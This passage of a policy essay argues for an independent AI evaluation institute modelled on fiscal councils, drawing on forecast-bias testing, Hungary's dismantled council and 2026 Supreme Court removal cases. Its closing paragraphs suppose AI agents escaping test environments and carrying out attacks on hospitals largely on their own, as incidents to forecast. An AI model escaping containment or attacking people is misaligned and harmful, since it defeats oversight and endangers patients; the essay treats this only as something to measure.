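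Drechsel also found that political pressure on the Fed affected people's inflation expectations much more than an ordinary interest rate cut did, probably because they could see the president applying it. An AI evaluator could have the same problem. If a minister publicly attacks her as alarmist and her next report is reassuring, many readers will suspect that she gave in, even if she didn't.

### Testing forecasts for bias

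An outsider can test a forecaster for bias without knowing whether anyone applied pressure. Suppose a finance ministry's growth forecasts over five years were wrong by +1.2, +0.8, −0.3, +1.5 and +0.9 percentage points, where a plus sign means that the forecast was too high. The average error is 0.82 points. An honest forecaster could also be too high on average through bad luck, so the test compares the average with how much the errors vary:

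*t* = average error ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √number of forecasts)

The standard deviation here is about 0.68, so *t* is 0.82 ÷ (0.68 ÷ √5), or about 2.7. With five forecasts, a ministry fails the usual test if *t* is above 2.78 or below −2.78, which would happen to an unbiased forecaster only 5 percent of the time. This ministry narrowly passes, although it was too optimistic in four of the five years.

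Five forecasts may therefore be too few to expose a real bias. If a sixth year left the average and the spread unchanged, *t* would rise to about 2.9 and the threshold would fall to 2.57, so the test would detect the bias. An investigator who had suspected optimism from the start could use a one-sided test, with a threshold of about 2.13, and detect the bias after five years. But she has to choose that test before she sees the errors, because choosing it afterwards would bias her own analysis.

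The test also assumes that each error is a separate piece of evidence. An AI institute that published 20 forecasts in the same month might get all of them wrong because of one unexpected breakthrough, so it would be better to make a few forecasts every quarter for several years.

### Hungary's council

Hungary set up a fiscal council in 2009 under George Kopits, a former International Monetary Fund economist. The council had its own analysts, and its members had nine-year terms. After Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010, the council criticized the new government's budget plans. By the end of the year, parliament had removed the council's funding, and its analysts lost their jobs. The government replaced the council's members with the head of the central bank, the head of the state audit office and a chairman chosen by the country's president.

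The new council had more legal power than the old one, since Hungary's 2011 constitution gave it a veto over the budget. But it had no substantial staff of its own to assess whether a veto was warranted. Economists who checked only whether Hungary had a council and what its legal powers were would have missed the damage.

### The Supreme Court's rulings on dismissals

On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court decided two cases on whether a law can stop a president from dismissing the head of an independent body, and it reached a different answer in each.

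In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected such officials. The commission writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and the court considered these all to be executive powers, which belong to the president. Similar protections at dozens of other commissions now look doubtful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

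The other case concerned Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire over alleged false statements on mortgage applications, which she denies making. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five of the nine justices held that the law could protect her. They wanted a "substantial threshold" for dismissal and said she should have received notice of the charges and a chance to respond. They also worried that if any past mistake could provide a pretext for dismissal, a governor would have that in mind when deciding how to vote, which is essentially how indirect politicization works.

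The justices justified this exception partly by comparing the Federal Reserve with the national bank that Congress founded in 1791. Future cases may depend on whether an office has a similar historical predecessor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Such a predecessor will be hard to find for an AI institute founded in 2023.

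A body that only tests models and publishes results has a better argument for independence from the president. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged that not every office created by Congress has executive power, although his examples were certain courts and the Federal Reserve. Testing a model doesn't force a company to do anything. If Congress also let the body license auditors or block a release, the president would have a much stronger claim to control it. American law therefore gives Congress a reason to keep assessment separate from enforcement.

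Congress could avoid most of this uncertainty by making the institute part of the legislature, like the CBO. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Roberts writing in *Slaughter* that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". An institute in the legislature couldn't enforce anything, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws.

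If the institute stays in the executive branch, Congress can still regulate how it makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of board members or a larger majority before an agency can act. But if an AI institute needed four votes out of five to publish, a president could stop every report by dismissing two members. The law should instead make publication automatic unless four members vote to delay it, so that dismissing members makes a report harder to stop.

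The Cook case also shows that a right to a hearing is worth much less when the person who wants the dismissal chooses the judges. Cook has kept her post for more than a year since Trump tried to dismiss her. In October 2026, weeks after the Fed raised interest rates against his wishes, he appointed a three-member committee to hear the allegations against her, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. The members are his chief economic adviser and two other administration officials. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported that Cook's lawyers called the panel a façade and said she would not appear. The committee has scheduled its hearing for December 14, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026).

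### Rules for an AI body

Most of these designs suggest a specific rule for an AI institute:

| Design in economic policy | Rule for an AI institute |
|---|---|
| The OBR must publish at least two forecasts a year | The institute must report on every model it tests by a fixed date |
| The OBR has a right to government information | The institute has a right to relevant intelligence, and to companies' models and logs |
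| A committee of MPs can veto the appointment and dismissal of the OBR's leaders | A committee with members from several parties has the same veto |
| The OBR must report on large measures even if nobody asks | The institute must report when ministers declare a powerful model safe without consulting it |
| The OBR may not examine alternative policies | The institute estimates risks and doesn't recommend bans |
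| Chile's panels supply inputs to the budget rule | Outside experts set assumptions before testing, such as how much help an attacker would have |
| The OBR assesses its past forecasts | The institute publishes its own errors every year |

The duty to report without being asked may be the most useful of these. Leaders press analysts hardest after committing themselves in public, when they also have the least reason to request another assessment. A legislature would have to define carefully what triggers this duty. Economists can measure 1 percent of GDP, but people will disagree about which AI models count as powerful and whether a minister's optimistic speech amounts to calling one safe.

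A fiscal council is a better model for an AI institute than a central bank. A central bank makes policy decisions, and people accept this partly because its goal is narrow. The British government, for instance, sets an inflation target of 2 percent and leaves the Bank of England to meet it. AI has no agreed equivalent. A single target would have to weigh a small chance of a biological attack against medical research, jobs and privacy, and voters should be able to remove the people who make that choice. Like a fiscal council, an institute can estimate the risk and leave the choice to elected officials.

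An AI institute's funding is also harder to protect than a central bank's. The Federal Reserve pays its expenses from its own income, mostly interest on bonds, so Congress can't punish it through the annual budget. An AI institute has no such income and will probably always depend on legislators or on fees from companies.

The OBR mostly needs information that the government already holds, such as tax receipts, so the 2011 act could require departments to hand it over. The evidence on AI belongs mainly to companies, several of them in other countries. An institute with the OBR's powers could obtain all the government's information and still be unable to test an unreleased model.

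Investors also help protect the OBR's independence. When Kwarteng sidelined it, they sold British government bonds within days, and new mortgages became more expensive. Investors don't sell bonds when a minister shelves a report on jailbreaks, so an AI institute's independence will depend more on law and on legislators who notice when a report is missing.

### Which AI forecasts could be scored

Economic forecasters learn within a year or two whether they were right about growth. Some AI forecasts would give an answer even sooner, while others might take a lifetime:

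| Forecast | Time until someone can score it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on a named hacking test by a given date | Months | Developers may train on similar questions |
| When an open-weight model will match today's leading model | Often less than a year | The answer depends on which tests evaluators choose |
| Whether outsiders will break a new model's safeguards within 90 days | 90 days | Evaluators must define "break" in advance |
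| How many serious incidents companies will report next year | A year | Companies may miss incidents or keep quiet |
| The chance of a catastrophic attack next year | Possibly decades | The event may never happen |

Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe matter most to ministers and are nearly impossible to check. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of a catastrophic attack at 2 percent a year and another puts it at 8 percent. The chance of ten years without an attack is about 82 percent if the first is right and about 43 percent if the second is, so a decade without one would favor the lower estimate by less than two to one.

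An institute could learn faster by forecasting the smaller failures that might come before a catastrophe. Aviation authorities study near misses because crashes are too rare to teach them enough. Evaluators could forecast how many times AI agents will leave their test environments in the next six months, or how many hospitals will report attacks that AI carried out largely on its own. They could publish the result beside the forecast, as the OBR does. If an evaluator predicted 10 escapes and there were 11, that would not prove her estimate of the risk of a catastrophe, but a minister would find it harder to dismiss her as an alarmist.
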